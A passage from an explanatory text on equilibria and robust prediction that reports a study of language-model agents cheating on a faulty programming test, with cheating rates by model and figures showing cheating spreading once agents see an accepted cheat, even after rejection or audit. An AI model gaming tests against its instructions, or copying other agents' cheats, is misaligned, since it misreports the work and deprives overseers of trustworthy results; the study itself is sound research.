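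Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, use the same device to predict what would happen if the rules of a market, such as an auction, changed. They report the best and worst outcomes over all epsilon-equilibria that fit the data, because participants may optimize imperfectly or the assumed payoffs may be slightly wrong. Computing these outcomes exactly is again NP-hard, and an approximate search can miss the extremes and make the range of predictions too narrow.

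### Language-model agents that copy each other

The behaviour of agents built on language models may not stay fixed when the other agents change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test, and an honest agent could fail the test or report it.

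When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round when they worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which was still empty at that point. A further experiment showed that the difference came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

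| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A low rate of cheating may therefore not stay low in a large team. If gpt-4.1 agents decide independently at first, the chance that at least one cheats is 31% in a team of four and 78% in a team of 16. Once one cheats, most of the team is likely to follow. As in the shop with two robust equilibria, identical agents can end up behaving very differently because of how they started.

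The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

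Game theory can accommodate some of this, because a strategy in a game with many steps is a rule for choosing actions based on what an agent has seen, and the rule can stay fixed while the actions change. But a developer who tests each agent alone sees only a small part of the rule. Holding teammates' past code constant would also give the wrong deviation gain, because one agent's cheating changes what the others do next.

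The copying is harder to explain as a best reply to new information about what gets accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% still copied, down from 96%. The agents could run the visible tests themselves, so some may have given the results more weight than the label.

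Vaid did not assign payoffs to the outcomes, so the experiments can't show how far the agents were from equilibrium, which depends on the payoffs used. If passing the tests is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, an honest agent has a nominal deviation gain of 1 and a cheating agent has none. By that measure, Claude was the furthest from equilibrium, although it followed the instructions. A robust agent whose uncertainty set included a large enough penalty for cheating would also have refused to cheat, whatever its teammates did, unless it took the acceptance of their work as evidence that there was no penalty.
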